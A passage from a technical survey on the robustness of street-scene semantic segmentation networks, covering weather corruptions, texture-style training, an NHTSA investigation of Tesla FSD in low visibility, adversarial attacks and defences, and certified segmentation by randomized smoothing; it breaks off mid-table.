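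Segmentation networks lose some position information even without blur, because they process the image on a coarse grid to take in a wide context with less computation. One common type of transformer divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. With the simplest decoder, it computes one set of class scores per patch and interpolates between them. A distant pedestrian can be narrower than a single patch. Neighbouring scores can still encode where the outline runs inside a patch, but then a small error in a score moves the outline.

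Noise hides weak contrast. Suppose a grey coat differs from the wall behind it by 0.1 and every pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in the difference between two neighbouring pixels is then 0.14, which is larger than the edge. The edge can still be recovered by averaging over strips 3 pixels wide on either side of a 30-pixel stretch of outline, which reduces the noise in the difference to about 0.015. Training only on clean images does little to reward such averaging, which may be one reason why noise reduces a network's accuracy so much.

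Mean IoU does not distinguish displaced outlines from missed objects or wrong labels. Under Gaussian noise, Xception-71's score drops from 78.6 to 14.9. Slightly displaced outlines cannot explain a drop that large, so the network must be mislabelling whole regions. The drop to 60.9 under defocus blur could come from any of the three errors. Kamann and Rother report that blurred images make networks overlook distant people or confuse them with riders. In their published example, the network labels riders as persons and large areas of road as sidewalk. At least part of the loss therefore comes from wrong labels inside regions, but the scores do not show how much. Measuring that would require Boundary IoU, or a score for pixels grouped by their distance from the true outline.

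### Design choices that helped and hurt

Kamann and Rother also changed one component of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained it. One was atrous convolution, whose filters read pixels with gaps between them and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights. Replacing it with ordinary convolution in the Xception-71 version lowered mIoU from 14.9 to 7.7 under Gaussian noise and from 60.9 to 57.9 under defocus blur. They suggest that neighbouring pixels in a blurred image carry nearly the same information, so a filter with gaps gathers more.

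Another change replaced the module that processes the image at several scales with one found by an automatic search for the highest accuracy on clean images. mIoU rose from 78.6 to 78.8 on clean images but fell from 14.9 to 7.3 under Gaussian noise and from 40.2 to 32.0 under JPEG compression. A comparison on clean images alone would therefore have favoured the less robust design.

The results most relevant to outlines concern the network's long-range link, which carries fine detail from early layers directly to the decoder, like the shortcuts in a U-Net. Early layers also contain more of the image noise, and the link can help or hurt depending on the rest of the network. Removing it lowered mIoU from 39.9 to 30.3 with ResNet-101 under camera-like noise, but raised mIoU from 17.0 to 21.3 with Xception-41, a smaller relative of Xception-71, under Gaussian noise.

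These lessons do not always apply to other images. On PASCAL VOC, a set of general photographs, atrous convolution gave no protection against blur. Kamann and Rother attribute this to the scarcity of small, distant objects in that dataset, the kind that networks without atrous convolution often missed on Cityscapes.

### Pretraining and real weather

Newer systems often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general visual features from a huge image collection. The BRAVO challenge tested several such systems. In one track, described in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024), every team trained its segmentation model on Cityscapes alone. The test images included real street scenes from ACDC in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and Cityscapes images altered with raindrops on the lens, light flares, pasted objects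 or replaced backgrounds. The test had no graded severity levels.

According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), ordinary models trained on one dataset, such as Cityscapes, typically do well only on similar data. The winning team took DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, added a single linear layer as the decoder, and fine-tuned the whole network.

The next table gives average mIoU over ACDC and the four synthetic sets. The last column gives the share of wrongly labelled pixels for which the model's confidence still passes a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled pixels.

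| Network | mIoU | Wrong pixels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, small, 16-pixel patches | 44.9 | 54.2% |
| DINOv2, small, 16-pixel patches | 66.5 | 44.3% |
| DINOv2, large, 16-pixel patches | 75.9 | 37.8% |
| DINOv2, large, 8-pixel patches | 76.7 | 38.8% |
| DINOv2, giant, 16-pixel patches | 77.6 | 37.6% |
| DINOv2, giant, with Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 63.6% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4 | 71.9% |

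DeiT III and the small DINOv2 model have the same basic architecture and decoder but differ in pretraining. DeiT III learned from ImageNet-1K, a labelled collection much smaller than DINOv2's dataset. The 21.6-point gap between them is therefore good evidence for the value of pretraining, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the training method. SegFormer-B5, an older transformer used as a baseline, slightly outscored the small DINOv2 model, so pretraining is not the only way to get a decent score.

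Halving the patch width raised mIoU by only 0.8 points. The team attributes the gain to finer detail, which would fit the argument about coarse grids. The challenge had no separate score for object boundaries, so a larger improvement there could have gone unnoticed.

More labelled data did not obviously help either. Teams in a second track could train on up to seven street datasets, but the best entry scored 69.3 on the combined measure of accuracy and confidence, compared with 69.8 for the winner of the Cityscapes-only track. The entries used different networks, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the data.

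BRAVO's scoring limits what it shows about boundaries in bad weather. It excludes pixels covered by a pasted object or the brightest part of a flare, so the scores do not measure whether an outline survives inside the glare. The averages for the backbones also combine ACDC with the synthetic sets. Real fog or snow could harm segmentation more than these figures suggest, because real weather changes the scene as well as the image. For example, snow can cover the kerb, leaving no edge for the camera to record. The results date from 2024, and newer backbones may do better.

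### Training on painted textures

If networks rely heavily on texture, changing the textures in their training images should force them to use shape. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this idea by repainting street photographs in the style of random paintings. Their method converts a photograph $c$ and a painting $s$ into features with a pretrained network $f$, then gives the photograph's features the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the painting's:

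$$z=\sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))}+\mu(f(s)).$$

A second network turns $z$ back into an image. The layout of the street stays the same, so the original labels still apply, but the road may now have the brushwork of a landscape painting. The researchers also divided some images into random cells and styled each cell after its own painting. Texture then often changes suddenly where there is no object boundary, so a network that treats every such change as a boundary will make mistakes during training.

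They trained DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone and SegFormer-B1, a small transformer, from scratch, with three runs per setting. To measure reliance on texture, they tested the networks on two altered versions of Cityscapes. One kept the outlines and smoothed away the textures. The other cut the images and their labels into 128 patches and shuffled them, which destroyed the shapes. The ordinary DeepLabV3+ scored 19.9 mIoU on the smoothed images and 29.8 on the shuffled ones, so it did better with texture alone than with shape alone. After training on images with 16 painted cells, it scored 41.4 on the smoothed images and 15.9 on the shuffled ones.

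Robustness to corruption improved as well. Hamscher and colleagues averaged mIoU over changes in contrast, blur, noise and other distortions, and divided the result by clean mIoU. For DeepLabV3+, this ratio rose from 27% to 54%. Since clean mIoU fell from 74.4 to 63.4, the average under corruption rose from about 20 to 34 points, so the gain is real and not just an effect of the lower clean score. SegFormer's ratio rose from 32.5% to 57.8% with four cells. (The first figure matches SegFormer's mIoU on the smoothed images to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error.)

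The average includes both untouched images and images with 1% of their original contrast or a Gaussian blur of 40 pixels. Painted training images helped a great deal against random noise, even when only a quarter of the cells had a new style. But a blurred outline is hard to locate whether or not the network relies on texture. DeepLabV3+ improved only slightly against blur, and only when every cell had a new style.

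The variety of textures in the painted images may matter more than any preference for shape. Greater reliance on shape does not fully explain the improvement, because networks trained on the smoothed images had the strongest shape preference, but DeepLabV3+ gained little robustness from that training. Hamscher and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on edge maps increased shape preference without improving robustness.

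The training also has a price on clean images, and some classes pay much more than others. These are the IoU scores of DeepLabV3+ on the original, uncorrupted test images:

| Class | Ordinary training | 16 painted cells |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Sidewalk | 84.2 | 76.5 |
| Person | 81.7 | 73.2 |
| Pole | 66.5 | 55.0 |
| Rider | 60.7 | 52.5 |
| Motorcycle | 59.7 | 33.9 |
| Mean of 19 classes | 74.4 | 63.4 |

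Even for poles, IoU does not distinguish boundary errors from missed objects. It is 67 if the mask of a 6-pixel-wide pole loses 1 pixel on each side, and also if a network outlines two out of three poles perfectly and misses the third. The ordinary network's score of 66.5 could come from either kind of error, and the class scores do not cover corrupted images. Repainting only half the cells sacrificed less accuracy on clean images, with an mIoU of 71.1, and robustness was closer to that of the fully painted version than to that of the original.

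### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash investigations provide some evidence from real roads. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents that might be related (NHTSA, 2026). An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, and this one covers about 3.2 million vehicles (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*).

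The alleged defect is limited to the FSD function that should detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function either missed the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The BRAVO results suggest why such self-monitoring is difficult. Even the best model in the table assigns more than a third of its wrong pixels enough confidence to pass.

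Tesla's responses to the investigation revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which is equivalent to a mask vanishing. The findings do not establish whether the camera images still contained a usable outline. If glare saturates part of the sensor, every pixel there has the same brightness and no network can recover the edge from that image. If some contrast remained, better software might have found the edge. Outsiders cannot easily check, because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

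Nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because the number of miles driven in such conditions is missing and NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for monthly mileage with and without FSD and for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

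## Street-scene segmentation under adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation, unlike fog or glare, can be too small to see and still make an ordinary segmentation network mislabel almost an entire street. Most studies of these attacks let every colour value change by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Strong edges in the image survive a change of that size, even when the outlines predicted by the network disappear.

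### One perturbation for two million pixels

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes one label. A segmentation network labels every pixel, about two million in a full-size Cityscapes image, and a single perturbation has to change as many of these labels as possible. A change to the perturbation that helps relabel one car may help another keep its label.

Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) copes badly with this. It usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which for each pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, show that a pixel's influence on this gradient grows as its label gets more wrong. If only two classes are plausible at a pixel, the gradient with respect to their scores has length

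$$\sqrt{2}\,(1-p).$$

A correctly labelled pixel with $p=0.9$ contributes 0.14, while a pixel that the attack has already flipped, with $p=0.01$, contributes 1.40. Most of each step therefore goes into increasing the error on pixels that are already wrong, which gains the attacker nothing.

### From DAG to SegPGD

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Cihang Xie and colleagues, 2017) presented an early attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which targets every pixel, assigning each a random wrong class. Each step uses only the pixels that still have their correct label, which avoids wasting effort on those already misclassified. The attack adds up these steps until enough pixels are wrong, without trying to keep the total perturbation small.

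In 2018, Anurag Arnab, Ondrej Miksik and Philip Torr published an extensive comparison of segmentation networks under the single-step FGSM attack and a repeated version of it. Networks kept an mIoU of about 50 at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, consider that result a large overestimate of robustness. Their own attack reduced a DeepLabV3+ network to an mIoU of 2.1 on Cityscapes with about half that budget.

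Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, kept the wrong pixels in the loss but changed their weight during the attack:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{correct}}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{wrong}}L_k,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

Here $HW$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is 0, so the attack targets only pixels that are still classified correctly. By the end $\lambda$ is close to one half, and misclassified and correctly classified pixels count almost equally. Keeping $\lambda$ at 0 throughout, as DAG in effect does, works less well because some misclassified pixels return to their correct label once the attack stops targeting them.

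Gu and colleagues also used the attack for adversarial training. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet on Cityscapes under ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255. The number in the first column is the number of attack steps per training image.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD, 3 | 71.3 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
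| SegPGD, 3 | 71.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 | 69.9 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 | 70.2 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

The three-step PGD network scores higher than the seven-step one after 10 attack steps, but far lower after 100. The seven-step networks level off at about 23 and lose only 4 points on clean images. Later attacks showed that they are less robust than these results suggested.

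### The smallest perturbation that ruins an image

Rony and colleagues designed an attack to find the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that causes 99% of labelled pixels to be misclassified, rather than the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget. Each pixel has its own penalty, whose weight rises while the pixel is classified correctly and falls once it is misclassified. The attack gradually excludes the 1% of pixels that are hardest to misclassify, and every step also shrinks the largest changes in the image.

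On Cityscapes, the median perturbation was 0.24/255 for DeepLabV3+ and 0.33/255 for SegFormer-B3, a transformer. DAG needed about 6/255 and 9/255, respectively. PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40 steps per trial failed on at least half of the images for both networks, even with no limit on how much it could change each pixel. Evidently, a fragile network can appear almost fully robust when an attack wastes gradient.

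Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so they cannot hold a perturbation of a quarter of a grey level, as Rony and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures therefore measure how close a network is to failure. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary file would need larger changes.

The attack was also run with a specific target, a smoothed map of the most common label at each position in the training images. This map looks like a plausible street, with road, buildings and sky in their usual places. The median perturbation that produced it was 1.15/255 for DeepLabV3+ and 0.65/255 for SegFormer-B3. A successful attack replaces nearly all the outlines of the actual scene with those of the target map.

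### Attack ensembles and overrated defences

No single attack works best on every network, so testers now combine several and keep the worst result for each image. Croce and colleagues built the ensemble SEA from three losses:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Its gradient fades to zero as a pixel becomes completely wrong, so lost pixels drop out by themselves.
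- Masked cross-entropy removes wrong pixels from the loss explicitly.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. A pixel on a pole then counts for more than one on the road.

The balanced version serves to attack mIoU, which depends on all test images together and so does not split into a separate goal for each image. For any class,

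$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\;\le\;\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

and the right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network labels correctly. Pushing that share down image by image also lowers the ceiling on mIoU.

Each attack runs for 300 steps. The first 90 use twice the permitted perturbation budget, and the next 90 use one and a half times the permitted budget. The attack then shrinks the perturbation to the permitted size and continues for the remaining 120 steps. Starting with a larger budget helps because searches confined to the permitted budget sometimes got stuck.

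The next table shows what SEA does to two versions of a convolutional network (UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone) on PASCAL VOC.

| Training | Budget | Correct pixels (%) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 93.4 | 77.2 |
| Standard | 0.25/255 | 70.0 | 36.9 |
| Standard | 1/255 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 92.7 | 75.2 |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 88.6 | 64.9 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 71.7 | 34.6 |
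| Adversarial | 12/255 | 28.1 | 5.5 |

At a perturbation size of 12/255, SegPGD alone would have put the trained network's pixel accuracy at 45.3% instead of 28.1%. DDC-AT, an earlier network that its developers had presented as robust, fell to 0.2% accuracy at 2/255.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, went further with ten attacks, including the SEA losses, DAG, the minimum-perturbation attack by Rony and colleagues and two of their own. They included street scenes, which Croce and colleagues had not. These are their results for PSPNet on half-size Cityscapes images at 8/255:

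| Training images | Correct pixels, clean (%) | Attacked (%) | mIoU, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 93.1 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 |
| Half perturbed (DDC-AT) | 92.8 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 0.0 |
| Half perturbed (SegPGD) | 91.8 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| All perturbed (PGD) | 83.8 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| All perturbed (SegPGD) | 83.3 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 20.3 |

Every network trained on an even mix of clean and perturbed images lost almost all its accuracy. Gu and colleagues' trained networks were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained them with the published code. The retrained networks may differ from the originals, but DDC-AT failed in its original form.

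The choice of attack greatly affects the score. Halmosi and colleagues also scored each image separately and averaged the results. By that measure, a DeepLabV3 network trained with DDC-AT scored 49.6 on clean street scenes and 45.3 under the DAG attack with small steps. Its score fell to 0.6 under one of their new attacks and to 0.02 under all ten attacks together.

The ensembles' figures are still upper bounds on robustness, but they may be close to the true values for some networks. For a larger version of the adversarially trained network above, Croce and colleagues measured 71.0% of pixels correct at 8/255, and Halmosi and colleagues measured 70.6%, although the second test used more attacks and prepared the images differently.

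All of these attacks use the weights of the network under attack. An attacker without those weights can compute a perturbation on another network and try it on the target. Gu and colleagues report that early studies, including Arnab's, found poor transfer between image scales or network designs, and that their own later attack overcame much of this problem. Cosgrove and Yuille found that perturbations computed against the edge detector HED also transfer to segmentation. A car maker therefore cannot rely on keeping its weights secret to prevent attacks.

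### Whether boundaries break first

There is a simple reason to expect outlines to move before anything else fails. A network puts a boundary where its scores for two classes are equal. The margin, which is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, is zero there and usually grows with distance from the line. If the margin grows by $g$ per pixel and a perturbation lowers it by $m$, the boundary moves by

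$$\frac{m}{g}$$

pixels. Suppose $g$ is 2 and $m$ is 6. The kerb then moves by 3 pixels, while the middle of the road, with a margin of perhaps 15, is still road.

This assumes that the perturbation lowers the margin by about the same amount everywhere, which an attacker has no reason to ensure. The labels of many pixels in the middle of a road depend on the same features of the wider scene, so changing those features could change all of those labels at once.

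Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, built an attack, EroSeg, on the idea that damage should start at weak pixels and spread. It begins with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is below 0.8. According to Song and colleagues, such pixels lie near object boundaries, in complex textures and on small objects. The threshold then rises at each step $t$:

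$$\tau_t=1-0.2\,e^{-0.8\,t}.$$

EroSeg's confidence cutoff for including pixels rises to 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five, so the attack soon includes all but the most confident pixels. It also gives objects a weight of 0.7 and background a weight of 0.3. On PASCAL VOC, EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 3 within 10 steps at a budget of 8/255. Ordinary PGD with 10 steps reduced mIoU to 8.6 for DeepLabV3 and 8.1 for PSPNet.

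The result shows that confidence is useful to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about boundaries, because Song and colleagues do not measure where the low-confidence pixels are or which pixels flip first. Also, because the threshold depends only on confidence, the damage spreads inward from an object's outline only if confidence rises steadily with distance from that outline.

In one test, attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 had hardly any effect, which seems to support a stable interior. But the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes at such pixels, as the formula $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$ shows, so the attack may have failed for lack of a usable signal. A different loss might flip the same pixels easily.

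Accuracy at different budgets gives a rough idea of how far the damage extends. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a strip reaching 3 pixels to either side of the outline of a 200 by 200 pixel object covers about 4,800 pixels, or 2.6% of the picture. The standard network in Croce and colleagues' tests lost the correct label on 23% of all pixels at a budget of only 0.25/255, far more than such strips could hold. If some budgets move only the outlines in the network's output, they must be even smaller.

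That stage could last much longer for the adversarially trained network. At 4/255 the network lost 4% of its pixels, which might be because outlines moved by a few pixels or because it missed a few small objects. At 12/255 it lost 65%, and most of those pixels must have been inside regions.

An attack can change the labels of whole regions without moving their outlines. The goal of an untargeted attack is only to produce wrong labels, so it would succeed completely if every car were labeled a truck and the road beneath it sidewalk, even if the boundary between them stayed in place. However, outlines can also be lost, as they were in the attack that imposed the layout of an average street.

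None of these studies scores pixels near object outlines separately, so the order in which boundaries and interiors fail remains unmeasured. PASCAL VOC makes such a score impossible because it leaves the pixels along outlines unlabelled, and Rony and colleagues therefore excluded them from both the attack and the score. Repeating the attacks on Cityscapes with gradually increasing perturbation budgets, and sorting the errors by distance from the true outline, would largely show which fails first.

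### What adversarial training costs and achieves

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In practice, adversarial training approximates the worst-case perturbation with a short attack. An attack of $k$ steps multiplies the training compute by about $k+1$, so five steps require about six times as much. Segmentation needs more steps than classification because weak attacks barely disturb the network, so it learns little from them.

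Croce and colleagues shortened adversarial training by starting from a backbone that already resisted attacks as an ImageNet classifier. After 50 passes through the PASCAL VOC training images with two attack steps, a network that started from the robust backbone classified 86.7% of pixels correctly under perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 2.6% for one that started from an ordinary backbone. The network with the ordinary backbone needed 300 passes to reach about the same accuracy as the robust one.

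The backbone that training starts from may also explain much of the loss of accuracy on clean images. When all its training images were perturbed, the PSPNet in the Cityscapes table fell from 66.3 to 31.2 mIoU. On PASCAL VOC, Halmosi and colleagues' version of this training took PSPNet from 68.9 to 23.3. Croce and colleagues trained PSPNet from a robust backbone and got 68.9 on clean images, against 74 to 76 for earlier PSPNet models in their comparison. However, they trained against smaller perturbations, 4/255 instead of 8/255, so the backbone may not explain the whole difference. None of these studies tested a robust backbone on street scenes.

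Training with EroSeg gave slightly better results than training with other attacks. DeepLabV3 trained on Cityscapes with seven-step EroSeg scored 50.9 on clean images and 25.4 under 20-step PGD. Training with PGD gave 46.7 and 21.9, and training with RP-PGD, the closest competitor, gave 50.5 and 24.6. But the EroSeg training objective combines clean and perturbed images, as did the methods that failed completely in Halmosi and colleagues' tests, and Song and colleagues tested the trained networks with nothing stronger than 20-step PGD and one other standard attack. Gu and colleagues' network, trained with three-step PGD, fell from 17.3 to 4.0 when the test attack went from 20 to 100 steps. The EroSeg-trained networks need to be tested against an ensemble of attacks before their scores count as evidence of progress.

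On Cityscapes at 8/255, the best result that has held up against an ensemble of attacks is about 70% of pixels correct and an mIoU of about 20. The gap between the two scores suggests that large surfaces such as road and buildings withstand the attacks much better than smaller classes.

Halmosi and colleagues found the same bias toward large objects on PASCAL VOC. The usual mIoU adds up the pixels of a class over all test images, so a few large birds can outweigh many small ones. Under attack, the smaller of Croce and colleagues' trained networks fell from 72.1 to 32.8 on this score, but from 74.1 to 13.2 when each image was scored separately and the results averaged. In their published examples, the attack removes small birds completely but leaves much of a large one. Training on perturbed images apparently made the network preserve large objects but not small ones.

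The two ways of averaging gave similar results on Cityscapes. This is weak evidence that distant pedestrians are segmented well, because one person near the camera can still dominate an image's score.

Background pixels can also hide failures on objects. Under attack, one PSPNet trained only on perturbed PASCAL VOC images labeled 46% of all pixels correctly but only 9% of object pixels, so most of the pixels it got right were background.

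### Posters and patches

An attacker can rarely control every pixel that a car's camera records, but could put up a poster by the road. Federico Nesti, Giulio Rossolini and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2022. They optimised patches to work despite changes such as scaling, used a driving simulator to adapt them to particular scenes, and put a printed billboard beside a real road. The patches disrupted segmentation in digital images but lost much of their effect outdoors. The printer, viewing angle, light and camera can all distort a printed pattern, whereas a digital perturbation reaches the network exactly as computed.

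Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, digitally altered part of an image and measured accuracy separately inside and outside the altered area. They tested 14 networks on Cityscapes, none of them adversarially trained. For natural corruptions, they divided each image into 256-by-256-pixel squares and altered about half of them at random. The table shows the percentage of pixels classified correctly when the altered squares contain the strongest Gaussian noise.

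| Network | Clean image | Noisy squares | Untouched squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 34.8 | 73.0 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 | 59.8 |
| DDRNet23 | 83.2 | 13.7 | 59.8 |

When noise covers some squares of an image, DeepLabV3 loses more than 22 points in the clean squares, so noise in one place can damage an outline elsewhere. Part of this loss may come from the artificial borders between noisy and clean squares, which match no object. SegFormer-B1 loses only 3 points in the clean squares. With synthetic snow, SegFormer again did best in the untouched squares, but no type of network was consistently best in the snowy ones.

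In the adversarial test, the perturbation was confined to a square at the centre of the image, and only errors outside the square were counted. A 100-by-100-pixel square lowered a transformer's accuracy outside it from 73% to 25% with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and to 17% with 32/255. Even in a half-size Cityscapes image, a square of that size covers just 2% of the area. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was much more robust.

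The likely cause is attention, which lets a transformer relate distant parts of an image. When noise covers one area, the network can use clean areas to interpret it. An attacker can use the same connections to spread an error from one small patch to the whole scene. In a convolutional network, a patch mostly affects the area around it, although PSPNet, which also gathers context from across the image, was badly affected by 200-by-200-pixel patches. Moving the patch to a corner made little difference to the transformers.

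The adversarial figures overstate the errors one doctored image can cause. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues ran three attacks in the same square, each aimed at the pixels that the earlier ones had failed to flip, and counted a pixel as wrong if any of the three succeeded. With the larger square, SegFormer's relative loss of accuracy grew from about 60% with one attack to 95% with five. The combined figures measure how many pixels at least one attack can flip, but no single image produces all of those errors, and a car responding to one frame would face only one of the attacks.

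The two kinds of network therefore ranked in nearly opposite order for resistance to natural corruption and resistance to local attacks. The only transformers tested were two sizes of SegFormer, which is too few to conclude that transformers are generally easier to attack. Transformers also held up better in tests that attacked the whole image. Rony and colleagues needed a slightly larger perturbation for SegFormer than for DeepLabV3+. After adversarial training on ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes, a transformer in Croce and colleagues' tests kept 33.3% of pixels correct at 8/255, compared with 26.4% for a convolutional network.

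Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a convolutional network and a SegFormer. With a suitable weighting, the combined system kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to local attacks and gained some of the SegFormer's tolerance of noise, without losing accuracy on clean images. The comparison is fair because they attacked the combined system directly. Their formula and text are inconsistent about which network a larger weight favours, so the best balance between the two is uncertain.

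## Certified segmentation and the pixels it leaves out

Certificates give a lower bound on a segmentation network's robustness, while attacks give an upper bound. Since 2021, researchers have been able to certify most pixels of a full-size street scene, though only against very small perturbations. The pixels they cannot certify are concentrated along the boundaries between classes.

### A vote among noisy copies

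Most of these proofs use randomized smoothing. The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, and runs the network on each copy. The most common label at each pixel becomes the output. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how large a perturbation must be before it can change the most common label.

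Suppose "road" wins a share $p$ of the votes at some pixel. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The most fragile network with the same $p$ would separate "road" from all other labels by a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$. The share of "road" would then fall to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

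where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any other network the share stays at least this high. "Road" keeps its majority as long as the expression exceeds one half, which holds for every perturbation smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.75$, the radius $R$ is $0.25\times0.674$, or 0.17. An attack of size 0.1 could lower the share of "road" from 75% to 61% at worst.

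The proof treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. But it covers only the outcome of the vote, not the network's answer on a single image, so a car's perception system would have to run the vote on every frame. The network must also be accurate on noisy images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a $\sigma$ of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255, so engineers retrain the network on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it.

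### SegCertify

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapts the vote to segmentation. Certifying every pixel at once raises two problems. First, a certificate for the whole image is only as strong as its least stable pixel allows. Second, the method can only estimate vote shares from a finite number of copies, so each pixel's certificate could be false. With a 0.1% risk at each of two million pixels, about 2,000 could be falsely certified.

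Their algorithm, SegCertify, deals with the first problem by abstaining. It sets a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half and leaves a pixel unlabelled unless it can establish that the top label's share exceeds $\tau$. All labelled pixels then have the same radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. The steps are:

1. Segment a few noisy copies, usually 10, and note the most frequent label at each pixel as its candidate.
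2. Segment a fresh set of copies, for example 100, and count how often each candidate wins. Fresh copies are necessary because the first set already favours the candidate.
3. For each pixel, compute the probability of a count at least this high if the true share were only $\tau$. This is the p-value.
4. Apply a correction for testing every pixel at once.
5. Keep the labels of the pixels that pass and leave the others unlabelled.

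The correction keeps the risk of even one false certificate in the image below a chosen $\alpha$, here 0.001. The simplest version, Bonferroni's, certifies a pixel only if its p-value is below $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of pixels. Holm's version sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection and certifies at least as many pixels.

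With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, a pixel whose top label appears in 60% of the draws stays unlabelled. On its own it would have a radius of 0.06, below the common radius of 0.17.

In practice the requirement is much stricter than 75%. A Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, so $\alpha/N$ is about $4.8\times10^{-10}$. With 100 copies, a candidate label has to win at least 98 times for its p-value to fall below that limit. Holm's version accepts 97 wins once about 77% of the pixels have passed. A pixel whose label truly wins 90% of the time should be certified, but it has a less than 1% chance of getting 97 or more wins. With more copies, such pixels could be certified, but the computation would take longer.

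Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images, using a network trained on noisy images. For the half-size results, SegCertify shrinks each noisy copy of an image to half size, segments it and enlarges the segmentation.

| Setting | Radius | Correct pixels | mIoU | Unlabelled | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 97% | 81 | 0% | 0.5 |
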